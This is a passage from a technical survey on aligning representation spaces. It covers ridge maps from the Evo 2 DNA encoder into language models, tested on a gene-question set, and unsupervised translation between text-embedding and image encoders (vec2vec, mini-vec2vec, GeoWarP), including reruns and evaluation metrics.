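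The encoders did supply relevant information. Linear probes on ESM3's output could distinguish proteins from the same family that differ in function, and so could probes on the vectors after BioReason-Pro's connector had converted them. For DNA binding, a probe on the converted vectors ranked a protein that binds DNA above one that doesn't 90% of the time, compared with 74% for BioReason-Pro itself. The evidence for BioReason is weaker. On 165 questions where the text didn't settle the answer, a probe on Evo 2's converted vectors got 73.5% right and a text-only method got 70.8%, a difference of four or five questions.

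Fang and colleagues then trained BioReason to name the DNA letters that had changed. It answered 67% of test questions correctly, and 12% after they shuffled the sequence. But most of the test sequences had also appeared in training. On new sequences, accuracy was only 15%, against 11% for always giving the most common change. After this training, BioReason's disease predictions still hardly depended on the DNA.

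The original BioReason team didn't release its trained weights, so these results come from versions trained in another study. The results still show that a system can have high accuracy, an informative encoder and a working linear layer even when its answers barely depend on the encoder.

### A ridge map instead of a trained connector

A connector trained on answers can learn to produce whatever vectors lead to the right words, as stitching layers trained on task loss do. Fatehi (2026), in *Inter-Model Semantic Hub*, ruled this out by using direct matching. The map is fitted only to reproduce vectors that the language model computes from text about a gene, without questions, answers or any feedback from the language model.

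The title refers to the *semantic hub hypothesis*, which holds that a language model represents equivalent inputs from different languages and modalities as similar hidden states in its intermediate layers. Fatehi asked whether a separate model of another modality could supply such states. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a gene's coding sequence through the frozen Evo 2 model, average the vectors from one layer over the whole sequence, and standardise each entry. Call the result x.
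2. Run the frozen language model on the gene's symbol, the name of its protein and a description of up to two sentences. Average the hidden states for each text at one early layer, then average the three results. Call this the target t.
3. Fit a ridge map from x to t on 8,319 human genes.
4. Give the language model a question with placeholders where the DNA belongs. At the chosen layer, replace the hidden state at each placeholder with the converted vector, and let the model continue.

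The map is

P(x) = μₜ + (x − μₓ)W

where μₓ and μₜ are the averages of the DNA vectors and the targets, and W comes from the ridge formula in the first section. As with the maps between language models, ridge regression produces vectors that are too close to the average. Fatehi therefore kept the direction of each vector's deviation from μₜ but reset its length:

ĥ(x) = μₜ + ρ · (P(x) − μₜ) / ‖P(x) − μₜ‖

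Here ρ is the average distance of the training targets from μₜ. If ρ is 10 and the map's output is 6 from μₜ, the formula moves the output to a distance of 10 in the same direction.

Computing the targets took one to two and a half minutes for each language model, and fitting the map took less than ten seconds.

### The questions and the test

Fatehi wrote a set of questions called GeneBlind, in which only the DNA identifies the gene. Each has five options, so guessing gives 20%. The questions ask for:

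- the broad biological pathway in which the gene's product takes part
- the group of diseases most often associated with harmful variants of the gene
- the process that a drug would have to block to disable the product
- a process that the products of two genes share

The options in a multiple-choice question can reveal the answer. In an earlier version of the questions, a model given only the options scored 28% to 31%. For the final version, Fatehi chose the wrong options without considering the properties of the right one. Ten methods that used only the options then scored 18% to 21% on development questions.

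To separate training genes from test genes, Fatehi linked any two whose proteins matched at 50% or more of their positions over at least half of both sequences. Each group of linked genes went entirely into the training, development or test set. More distant relatives could still be split between the training and test sets. At a looser threshold of 30%, nearly half of the test questions concerned a gene with a relative in the training set.

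Fatehi fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran the test once, on 7,208 questions about 2,471 genes. Fatehi amended the plan twice, both times before the test questions existed. One amendment changed the rule for choosing Mistral-7B's layer after the original rule had failed. The other added OLMo-2-7B, whose development results Fatehi already knew. The main measure, the gain, was accuracy with a gene's real DNA minus accuracy with a shuffled copy.

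| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real DNA | 41.8% | 46.0% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| Accuracy, shuffled DNA | 19.6% | 19.9% | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| Gain in points | 22.2 | 26.1 | 16.7 | 18.4 |
| Gain from copying the nearest training gene | 18.4 | 22.0 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Gain after refitting without relatives | 19.3 | 23.2 | 14.5 | 16.1 |

The gains are statistically clear for all four models. Even the lowest confidence bound, 14.2 points for Mistral-7B, is far above 4 points, the plan's smallest effect of interest.

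The accuracy of 37% to 46% is partly limited by the language models, which can't answer every question correctly. When Fatehi inserted a model's own representation of the gene's symbol, name and description, accuracy was 20 to 33 points higher than with zeros inserted. The DNA map achieved 81% to 95% of that improvement.

### Controls

The shuffled copies keep the count of every five-letter combination, so two sequences with the same short patterns in a different order give very different results. Fatehi also ran several controls that break the link between a gene and its description in other ways:

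- *Swapped genes.* Each question received the converted vector of an unrelated gene. The vector came from real DNA but identified the wrong gene.
- *Permuted pairings.* Fatehi refitted the map five times with the training genes matched to the wrong descriptions.
- *Random maps.* A matrix of random numbers replaced the fitted one, and the length correction stayed in place.

On the test set, all of these stayed within 2 points of the accuracy with zeros in the placeholders. To improve the answers, the map therefore has to come from correct pairs and the DNA from the right gene; a normal-looking vector is not enough.

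The language models might also have learned some gene sequences from their training text. To check this, Fatehi pasted the coding sequences into the prompt as letters. All four models stayed at chance, with differences of at most 0.3 points between real and shuffled letters. When the prompt gave the gene's symbol instead, accuracy on the same development questions was 41% to 59%. The models had a good deal of information about the genes but couldn't identify them from the letters, so the gain depends on Evo 2.

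In the most informative control, Fatehi replaced the map's output with the text representation of the training gene whose Evo 2 vector was most similar. This lookup achieved 72% to 84% of the map's gain. The map beat it by 3.0 to 5.2 points, and the confidence intervals for this difference exclude zero for every model.

Most of the result therefore requires only that genes close together in Evo 2's space have similar descriptions. The linear map adds a smaller amount, but its advantage over the lookup grows when the training set contains no relatives of the test genes. After Fatehi removed every training gene related to a test gene, the lookup's gain fell to between 10 and 17 points, and the refitted map beat it by 4.7 to 6.6 points. Very distant relatives may have remained, since the looser threshold still misses some.

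Shared words also explain part of the gain. In about a fifth of the questions, the correct option contained a word from the gene's description. Questions without this overlap still gained 16 to 25 points over zeros.

### Where the converted vectors work

The converted vectors improved the answers only when Fatehi inserted them at fairly early layers. Mistral-7B gained about 20 points on development questions when the vectors were inserted after layers 6 to 8 of 32, but nothing from layer 12 onwards. The map fitted the later layers almost as well, predicting 33% of the variance in the targets for held-out training genes at layer 7 and 29% at layer 13.

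When Fatehi inserted Mistral-7B's own representation of a gene's description at those later layers, the model did not use it either, so the map did not cause the failure. By that depth, the model apparently no longer uses new information inserted at the placeholders.

Inserting the vectors worked at layers 9% to 27% of the way through the four models, before the layers most associated with a shared semantic hub. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, inserting the vectors at the hub layer improved the score by only 0.7 points. The hub's hidden states may still be shared across modalities, but an outside vector has to be inserted earlier to affect the answer.

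### Rotation and trained connectors

A rotation is nearly enough to translate between two language models, so Fatehi tried one between Evo 2 and the language models. These tests used development questions and five models, including the larger Qwen3.8-27B.

| Receiver | Gain with ridge map | Gain with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.4 | 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 17.2 | 10.0 |
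| OLMo-2-7B | 20.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 23.4 | 12.6 |

The rotation kept 39% to 65% of the ridge map's gain. Correcting the length of each vector raised the lowest figure to 48% but left the highest unchanged. Fatehi concludes that Evo 2's space is not close to a rotation of a language model's text space, whereas another language model's space is.

A likely reason is that DNA vectors vary in many directions that have no counterpart in a gene's description. A ridge map can shrink those directions, but a rotation can't. Standardising the entries may have made this worse by giving minor directions as much variance as major ones. The rotation still produced a gain of at least 9 points in every model, so the two spaces share some of their shape.

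The DNA map could be reused with a different language model without new DNA data. Fatehi fitted further ridge maps between pairs of language models, using only text about genes, and passed the DNA map's output through them. In all twelve combinations, the gain was within 0.9 points of the gain from a DNA map fitted directly to the receiving language model.

For comparison, Fatehi tested connectors trained in the usual way. These were nonlinear networks between a frozen Evo 2 and a frozen language model, trained on gene descriptions and multiple-choice questions. Results varied widely with the random seed that set the starting weights:

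| Receiver | Gains of trained connectors, by seed | Mean | Ridge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.2, 20.1, 20.6 | 17.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.3, 18.6, 9.5, 0.8, 16.2 | 13.9 | 26.1 |

One of the five connectors for the 27B model made almost no use of the DNA, although each took about ten hours of computation on a high-end processor. Someone who trained only that connector might conclude that Evo 2 and Qwen have little in common, even though the best connector suggests the opposite. The ridge map avoids this problem because it has a single solution for given data and settings.

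But the comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the trained connectors. A fault in the training schedule gave them 1,719 steps on multiple-choice questions instead of the intended 4,557, and their training questions came from the earlier version with leaky options. The averages are also uncertain because there were so few seeds. Fatehi therefore calls the two methods comparable and doesn't claim the ridge map is better.

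### Altered DNA and genes from other species

After the main test, Fatehi ran exploratory checks on two larger language models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one check, Fatehi altered each gene's DNA before Evo 2 processed it.

Deleting a single letter near the start shifts all the later triplets, so the resulting protein is nonsense after its first ten amino acids. Changing one early triplet into a stop signal cuts the protein off almost at once. Neither change affected accuracy by more than 0.3 points. Fatehi also replaced 42% of the letters without changing the protein, which is possible because several triplets stand for the same amino acid. This lowered accuracy by 4.6 points in Qwen and 2.8 in DeepSeek. Reversing the DNA reduced both models' accuracy to chance.

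The answers thus depend on how closely the DNA string resembles Evo 2's training data, not on whether it would produce a working protein. The language model receives much the same vector for a healthy gene and for one broken by a small change. This may be partly because the procedure averages Evo 2's vectors over the whole sequence, which dilutes the effect of a single letter.

The other check used 1,635 questions about genes from yeast, a plant, a bacterium and an archaeon (a single-celled organism distinct from bacteria). The questions asked for broad functions, such as the kind of reaction an enzyme carries out. Fatehi used the map fitted on human genes, grouped the test genes by whether they had a related human gene, and compared the map with two methods that copy from human genes. One found the nearest human gene in Evo 2's space and inserted its text representation. The other found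 the most similar human protein sequence and copied its annotation.

| Human relative | Map, Qwen | Nearest gene, Qwen | Map, DeepSeek | Nearest gene, DeepSeek | Sequence search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 34.8% | 39.2% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 69.6% |
| Remote | 29.8% | 28.5% | 36.7% | 32.0% | 23.7% |
| None found | 35.6% | 23.2% | 39.5% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Ordinary sequence search is far better than the map when a clear relative exists. When there is none, both ways of copying fall close to chance, but the map still reaches 36% and 40%. In this second group, DNA from another gene of the same organism gave 22% to 24%, so species identity alone doesn't explain the map's results.

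The map between DNA and text, which the researcher fitted on human genes, also works to some degree for bacterial genes with no known human counterpart. This is the study's best evidence that the map does more than look up a related gene.

The nature of the relation is less clear. Some broad classes of protein are associated with simple properties of the sequence, and Fatehi didn't test whether these explain the result. The shuffled copies rule out counts of short letter combinations as a complete explanation, unless Evo 2 represents shuffled DNA so abnormally that the map can't use the information that remains. They don't rule out patterns that depend on how the letters are grouped into triplets.

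### Gene identity as the transferred information

Fatehi thinks the converted vector indicates which gene the DNA comes from, or at least what kind of gene, and that the language model answers from knowledge it already has. The results with swapped genes, nearest neighbours and broken genes all fit this, as do those from a version of the map whose only target was the gene's symbol. That version gained 10 to 19 points, and in three of the four models its gain was within 2 points of that from a version that used only the description.

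A vector can be useful without identifying one exact gene. Related genes often have similar symbols, such as SLC6A3 and SLC6A4, which both encode transporter proteins. A vector near several such symbols could indicate the family, which is often enough to choose a pathway from five options. For a gene with no human relative, the vector can only indicate a kind of gene, because the map had no close example to point to.

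On this reading, the experiment shows that Evo 2 distinguishes genes in a way that partly matches how text describes them. It doesn't show that the language model gained any knowledge about sequences, because none of the results required it to answer anything about a gene that its training text didn't already cover. Predicting the effect of a new mutation would require such knowledge, but Fatehi didn't test this task, and the results with broken genes are discouraging for it.

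The same procedure worked with ESMC, a protein model, in place of Evo 2. It gained 19.0 to 25.8 points on development questions, but the map was not clearly better than copying from the nearest training protein in any of the four models. This agrees with earlier evidence that retrieval can match protein-to-text generators, and Fatehi doesn't present the result as a learned translation from protein to text.

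The study has other limits. All the DNA results come from one layer of one encoder, and the main test is a single run on one set of questions. Fatehi chose the design from about 25 variants using development genes, so only the test set gives an unbiased estimate. Performance on questions about diseases improved by only 4 to 9 points. The rotation comparison used development questions, and Fatehi ran the checks on altered and non-human DNA once each, outside the fixed plan.

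The four language models in the main test are also much smaller than the leading models of late 2026. A model with more knowledge of genes could score higher with the same DNA vectors. In the checks on larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 64% of the questions from the gene's name alone, compared with 56% for Qwen3.8-27B. Adding the DNA map raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 28 points and Qwen3.8-27B's by 23.

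## Translating between text-embedding models without paired data

The maps described so far all depended on labels or paired data. It is harder to translate between two text encoders using only a collection of embeddings from each, with no texts in common. The only clue is that the two clouds of points may have the same shape. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented the first method for doing this, vec2vec, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*.

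### Origins in word translation

The idea comes from work on single words. A word-embedding model gives each word in a language one vector, and models trained separately on English and Spanish text arrange their words in similar ways. Researchers first fitted linear maps between such models from a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did without the dictionary, in two stages:

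1. They trained a linear map together with a second network, the *discriminator*. The discriminator learned to tell converted English vectors from genuine Spanish ones, and the map learned to fool it. This is called *adversarial training*.
2. They took frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours after conversion, treated them as a dictionary and solved the Procrustes problem.

From English to Italian, this found the right word 66.2% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary.

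The method was unreliable. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) report that it found the right Spanish translation for 82% of English words, but the right Estonian, Finnish or Greek translation for fewer than 0.1%. When they instead started the second stage from words spelled identically in both languages, accuracy was 31% for Estonian, 28% for Finnish and 43% for Greek. About one adversarial run in ten also did reasonably well on these languages, depending on the random seed. The spaces therefore shared usable structure that most runs failed to find.

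Whole texts are harder to align than words because a sentence in one collection of texts usually has no exact counterpart in the other, while most English words have one in Spanish.

### How vec2vec works

Let x be an embedding from the first encoder and y an embedding from the second. vec2vec has five trained parts, all small nonlinear networks. The input adapters A₁ and A₂ convert each encoder's embeddings into vectors of a common size. A shared network T processes these, and the output adapters B₁ and B₂ convert the result back into each encoder's space. Different combinations of parts give two translations and two reconstructions:

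F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))), from the first space to the second

F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y))), from the second space to the first

R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))) and R₂(y) = B₂(T(A₂(y))), back to the starting space

Both encoders stay frozen, and vec2vec never runs them. It trains only on their stored embeddings, with four kinds of loss.

The *adversarial loss* makes translated vectors look like genuine ones. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a vector really came from the second encoder. D is trained to increase

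average of log D(y) + average of log(1 − D(F₁(x)))

while F₁ is trained to reduce it. A second discriminator does the same in the first encoder's space. Two more work on the output of T, where they push the vectors from the two encoders to become indistinguishable.

The *reconstruction loss* keeps the adapters from discarding information:

‖R₁(x) − x‖² + ‖R₂(y) − y‖²

The *cycle-consistency loss* requires a round trip through the other space to end where it began:

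‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + ‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

These three losses could all be low for a useless translation. Suppose each collection has clusters of texts about cooking, football and tax law. If F₁ sends cooking to football, football to tax law and tax law to cooking, the discriminator can still classify the output as genuine. If F₂ reverses this mapping, the round trip is perfect too.

The fourth loss, *vector space preservation*, penalises such a shuffle by requiring translation to keep the similarities between texts. For a batch of n embeddings from each encoder, it is

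(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ [ (xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))² + (yᵢ·yⱼ − F₂(yᵢ)·F₂(yⱼ))² ]

The formula printed in the paper compares dot products between embeddings from one collection with dot products between translated embeddings of different texts from the other. The version here compares the same texts before and after translation, as the stated purpose requires. If cooking is closer to football than to tax law in both spaces, the shuffled translation breaks that relation and the loss rises. As with the three labelled points in the first section, this works only if the distances are irregular enough that no wrong matching preserves them.

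Training minimises a weighted sum of all four. The weights matter a great deal, as the ablations show.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

Jha and colleagues used five text encoders that produce embeddings of 768 numbers. GTE, E5 and Stella start from BERT, an older language model, while GTR starts from T5 and Granite from RoBERTa. For each pair of encoders, they trained vec2vec on embeddings of two separate sets of a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers.

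To test a translation, they ranked 8,192 candidate embeddings in the receiver's space by their similarity to the translated vector. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the true match came first, and *mean rank* is its average position, where 1 is perfect and about 4,096 is chance. Some of the 20 results were:

| Source and receiver | Mean cosine to true match | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank | Top-1 without translation |
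|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 | 0% |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 2.88 | 0% |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 82% | 2.56 | 0% |
| Stella to GTE | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| GTE to E5 | 0.87 | 99% | 5.19 | 100% |

The last two rows provide little evidence about vec2vec, because embeddings from the three BERT-based encoders already match almost perfectly without translation. This is true of six of the 20 results. In the other 14, untranslated embeddings did no better than chance, while vec2vec reached 82% to 100%, which is strong evidence that it found the right correspondence.

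Cosine similarity is a poor guide to success here. Jha and colleagues also tried *optimal transport*, a family of methods that match two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch, and gave it embeddings of the same texts in both spaces. Translating from Granite to GTE, it reached an average cosine of 0.85, almost the same as vec2vec's 0.87, but its top-1 accuracy was 0%, probably again because all of an encoder's embeddings share a large component.

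The translators also worked on tweets, although they had been trained on Wikipedia text. With 800 candidates, top-1 accuracy was at least 80% in 19 of 20 cases. They did much worse on medical records, where accuracy among 8,192 records ranged from 1% to 60% between encoders with different starting models. When translating GTR embeddings to E5, accuracy was 84% on Natural Questions but 1% on medical records, although the average cosine was nearly the same (0.83 and 0.82).

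The retrieval errors on medical records seem to come from the translator rather than from the records' similarity to each other. With the BERT-based encoders GTE and E5, untranslated GTE embeddings found the right E5 record 98% of the time. Translation lost distinctions that both encoders make, reducing the rate to 54%.

Results were also weak with CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Its text encoder embedded the same Natural Questions texts. Accuracy was 35% from Granite to CLIP and 72% from CLIP to Granite, but 0% in both directions between CLIP and GTE. The researchers also used the Granite-to-CLIP translator to search 5,000 photographs by caption. The right photograph was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings and 0.3% by chance.

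Differences in size were less of an obstacle. Accuracy among 1,024 candidates was 92% in one direction and 88% in the other when translating between GTE and a Qwen encoder with 4 billion parameters and 2,560 numbers per embedding.

Translated embeddings can leak private information. For some pairs of encoders, Jha and colleagues used only the translated embeddings of a sample of company emails to extract information about as many as 80% of the emails.

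### Ablations and data

To see which parts of vec2vec mattered, Jha and colleagues removed them from the GTE-to-GTR translator:

| Version | Top-1 accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 91% | 2.6 |
| Without vector space preservation | 0% | 4,197 |
| Without cycle consistency | 0% | 3,941 |
| Without discriminators in the shared space | 0% | 3,897 |
| Without tuning of training settings | 0% | 4,012 |

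The vec2vec paper concludes that each component is critical. But the complete method also fails often, depending on its random starting weights. The paper gives only one result for each ablation, so a failure is weak evidence that the missing component was necessary. The last row of the table still shows that training vec2vec with slightly unsuitable settings may produce nothing useful.

The method needs more embeddings than paired fitting usually does, but fewer than a million. With a million GTR embeddings and only 10,000 from GTE, accuracy was 1%. It rose to 81% with 50,000 GTE embeddings and 92% with 500,000, after which more data did not help.

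### The strong Platonic representation hypothesis

Jha and colleagues present these results as evidence for a "strong" version of the Platonic representation hypothesis. They conjecture that networks with "the same objective and modality" but different training data and architectures converge to a universal space closely enough that one can learn to translate between their representations without paired data.

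Huh and colleagues proposed that representations converge across modalities and objectives, but only suggested that this might make unpaired translation possible. The strong version of their hypothesis is that such translation is possible, but it does not cover encoders of different modalities. Translating between a protein encoder and a text encoder would therefore go beyond its claim, and failing to do so would not refute it. Even the CLIP results fall partly outside its scope, because CLIP's training objective involves images.

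Later work has also tested the claim outside text. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that one orthogonal map per person was enough to align embeddings of different people's brain responses to images. The correct match ranked first 82% of the time across 56 ordered pairs of people. The paper describes this result as consistent with the strong hypothesis in the visual domain.

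### FOSCTTM

Mean rank depends on how many candidates there are, which makes experiments hard to compare. FOSCTTM, short for "fraction of samples closer than the true match", corrects for this. For each translated vector, count the candidates that lie closer to it than its true match does and divide by the number of other candidates. Then average over all the vectors:

FOSCTTM = (mean rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

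A perfect translation scores 0 and a random one scores about 0.5. For vec2vec from GTE to GTR, the mean rank is 2.64 among 8,192 candidates, which gives a score of (2.64 − 1) / (8,192 − 1), or about 0.0002.

A low FOSCTTM doesn't guarantee that the translation can identify individual texts. If every true match ranked 83rd among 8,192 candidates, FOSCTTM would be 0.01, but top-1 accuracy would be 0%. Because FOSCTTM is an average, a score of 0.05 might mean that every match is slightly off, or that nine in ten texts translate perfectly and the rest do no better than chance.

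### Matching clusters instead of adversarial training

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced all of vec2vec's networks with a linear map. The method starts from the idea that two large collections of similar texts should contain the same broad topics, even if they have no text in common. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector from each collection and scale every embedding to length 1.
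2. Group each collection into 20 clusters and find the centre of each cluster.
3. Match the two sets of centres by their similarities, as explained below.
4. Describe every embedding by its cosines to the 20 centres in its own space, listed in the matched order. These are the relative representations used earlier for stitching, with matched cluster centres in place of paired anchors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times and join the lists, which gives each embedding 600 numbers.
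6. For each source embedding, find the 50 receiver embeddings with the most similar lists and average them. Treat the average as its match and solve the Procrustes problem.
7. Refine the map by converting a sample of source embeddings, averaging the 50 nearest receiver embeddings to each, and solving again. Repeat this up to 100 times, moving halfway towards the new solution each time.
8. Make one last correction by matching 500 finer clusters, with the converted source centres as the starting point for clustering the receiver's space.

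Step 3 does the work that would otherwise need pairs. Let Sᴬ hold the cosines between all pairs of centres in the first space and Sᴮ those in the second. The method looks for the reordering π that makes the two tables agree best, by maximising

Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

This is the three-point example from the first section, but with 20 points and some noise. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to check, so Dar used a search that improves a random order by small changes, ran it 30 times and kept the order with the highest score.

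Steps 6 and 7 average 50 neighbours because the two collections lack exact matches. A question about Roman emperors may have no counterpart in the other collection, but the average of 50 texts on similar subjects should lie near where its counterpart would be. Because step 7 averages successive rotations, the final map is linear but not exactly a rotation.

Dar tested all 20 ordered pairs of the five encoders on 60,000 sentences from Natural Questions, 8,192 of them for evaluation. Top-1 accuracy was 96% to 100%, and the mean rank never exceeded 1.10. On E5 to GTR, the hardest pair for vec2vec, Dar's method reached 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. Dar took vec2vec's figures from the original paper, so the two methods were not tested on exactly the same texts.

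Results for GTR and GTE were less stable than for the other model pairs. They often ended in a worse solution with 20 clusters, so Dar used 30. Occasional failures remained when translating from GTR to GTE, but these were mild, with top-1 accuracy of about 90%. However, it is easier to recognise that two models need different settings when paired data is available to check the translations.

The result also makes vec2vec easier to interpret. Its nonlinear networks could have bent one space to fit another, and success would then have required less similarity between the encoders. Dar's map can hardly bend a space, so the encoders' spaces must be close to rotations of each other, as the hidden states of separately trained language models are. Their shapes must also be irregular enough for the rotation to be found from them.

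### The 2026 rerun

In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods on the five encoders and also trained GeoWarP, their own method for finding an orthogonal map without pairs. They used 250,000 passages from Natural Questions for each encoder and averaged the results over five random seeds. The table lists their mean ranks among 8,192 candidates next to those Jha and colleagues had published.

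| Source and receiver | vec2vec, published | vec2vec, rerun | mini-vec2vec, rerun | GeoWarP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to E5 | 1.1 | 4,186 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Granite to GTE | 1.2 | 3,449 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Granite to GTR | 1.2 | 3,335 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Granite to Stella | 1.1 | 3,994 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GTE to E5 | 5.2 | 2,345 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| GTR to E5 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GTR to GTE | 2.3 | 4,333 | 20.6 | 1.1 |
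| GTR to Stella | 1.0 | 4,226 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Stella to E5 | 1.0 | 2,538 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Stella to GTE | 1.0 | 1,143 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

vec2vec's average FOSCTTM was 0.41, and on five of the ten pairs it stayed near chance, between 0.49 and 0.53. Its published ranks for the same pairs correspond to an average of 0.0001. mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003 and GeoWarP 0.0000. vec2vec did best on the three pairs of BERT-based encoders, but those are the pairs whose embeddings match without any translation, so on average it made them worse.

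The linear methods succeeded on the same encoders, so vec2vec must have failed because its training didn't find the encoders' shared structure. The same kind of failure occurred with Estonian and Finnish words.

### Choosing the best of several runs

Much of the gap between the two sets of vec2vec results probably comes from how the researchers handled failed runs. Jha and colleagues report that they selected the best of several initialisations because some runs fail. Within a fixed training time, 14 of 15 runs reached 80% top-1 accuracy when the two encoders had the same starting model, but only 3 of 15 did when the starting models differed.

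If one run in five succeeds, the best of ten runs will be a success 89% of the time. But if successful runs have a FOSCTTM near 0 and the rest end at chance, which is 0.5, the average over all runs is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. In the rerun, the seven pairs with different starting models averaged 0.48, so selecting the best of several runs could explain most of their difference from the published results.

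It can't explain everything, because the three BERT-based pairs averaged 0.25 in the rerun, when nearly every run should have succeeded based on the original stability test. The rerun used a quarter as much data, but this is unlikely to be the main cause, since vec2vec had worked with 50,000 embeddings on one side. Unsuitable training settings are a more plausible cause, because the untuned version did badly in the ablations.

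Selecting the best run is a legitimate way to prove that a translation exists, because the best of a few random maps would never find the right text among 8,192 candidates 95% of the time. But the best run is a misleading guide to what someone without pairs can expect, unless that person could also have identified it. Jha and colleagues don't say how they chose the best run, and their stability test measures top-1 accuracy, which requires pairs.

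Conneau and colleagues chose among versions of their word map without using a dictionary. They translated the 10,000 most frequent words and measured how close each converted vector was to its supposed translation. This measure tracked the true accuracy closely in the training run they show. Schnaus and colleagues report averages across seeds because they believe nobody can select the best seed without supervision, which is too strong as a general rule.

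Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, searched for a rotation between two image classifiers from 50 random starting points and kept the one that brought the two sets of vectors closest together overall. Stitched with that rotation, the networks were 96.6% accurate on handwritten digits and 72.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.8% and 73.5% for a rotation fitted on pairs. The method was less reliable on word embeddings and CLIP embeddings, which often still needed some pairs. Selecting by a similar measure of overall closeness might have made vec2vec work in the rerun, but this has not been tested.

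mini-vec2vec and GeoWarP mostly avoid the problem by combining many rough matchings within one run, so that the errors of bad ones tend to cancel. For GTR and GTE, GeoWarP's starting map had an average FOSCTTM of 0.10 when it came from one round of cluster matching and 0.0003 when it came from 30. The remaining weak spot in the rerun, mini-vec2vec's mean rank of 20.6 from GTR to GTE, varied so much between seeds that it probably reflects one bad run out of five.

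All three studies of text encoders drew both collections from Natural Questions, which made the problem easier. The texts were different, but the mix of topics was the same, which helps both a discriminator and a method that matches clusters. Søgaard and colleagues found that unsupervised word translation became much worse when the two languages' texts came from different domains, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. Someone who obtains embeddings of unknown documents may face the same difficulty, even if the two encoders agree closely.

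## Translating between modalities without paired data

Matching images with text is harder than matching text with text. Two text encoders can process the same sentence, and their spaces are close to rotations of each other, whereas an image encoder and a text encoder share no inputs. Captions also leave out most of what a photograph shows, and the photograph doesn't determine which details a person will mention, so no map can send every photograph exactly to its own caption.

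Schnaus and colleagues, who reran vec2vec, used paired images and captions to test which parts of the geometry the two modalities share. They grouped the pairs into clusters and found that the arrangement of cluster centres was much more similar across the two spaces than the arrangement of items within a cluster. For example, both kinds of model might place food far from trains but differ in which two plates of food they place closest together. The ten directions in which the embeddings varied most also accounted for most of the agreement on every measure except neighbour overlap. Because the agreement is mostly coarse, many wrong matchings fit almost as well as the right one.

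### From class names to whole collections

In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) began with the much smaller problem of matching class names to classes of images. They represented each class of images by one combined embedding and each name by a text embedding, then looked for the assignment of names to classes that best preserved the distances between embeddings. In tests on four datasets, they could solve many such problems without paired data.

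Two things made this task easier. The researchers combined the pictures in each class, which removed the differences between them but required knowing which pictures belonged together. They also developed a technique for finding sets of classes likely to match well, so some of the results are for favourable cases.

GeoWarP, which Schnaus and colleagues published in October 2026, matches individual embeddings and needs no class labels. It builds on mini-vec2vec. After centring both collections and scaling every embedding to length 1, it works as follows:

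1. Draw 10,000 embeddings at random from each space and group each sample into 30 clusters.
2. Match the two sets of cluster centres one to one, choosing the matching with the highest CKA.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 thirty times with new samples.
4. Score each combination of an image embedding x and a caption embedding y by averaging (x · a)(y · b) over all the matched centres a and b. The score is high if x and y lie near matching centres.
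5. Guess which caption goes with which image by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. To save computation, do this in blocks of 10,000.
6. Fit an orthogonal map W to the guessed pairs with the Procrustes formula.
7. Draw new samples, convert the images with W, guess pairs again from the cosines and refit W. Repeat this 100 times.

Step 7 looks for the map W and the pairing π that maximise

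average of (xᵢW) · y_π(i)

The Procrustes formula finds the best map for a given pairing, and a standard algorithm finds the best pairing for a given map. Alternating between these two steps can still settle on a wrong solution, so the result depends heavily on the starting point.

As with mini-vec2vec, the two collections have no exact matches, so a guessed pair can at best contain similar items, such as a photograph of one dog and a caption about another dog.

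The quality of the matching in step 2 matters most. GeoWarP uses a stronger search algorithm than mini-vec2vec. On a benchmark, this algorithm found the provably best matching for up to 40 classes. With the image encoder DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, one round of cluster matching gave a FOSCTTM of 0.148, and thirty rounds gave 0.076. The refinement in step 7 lowered it to 0.020.

### Results for images and captions

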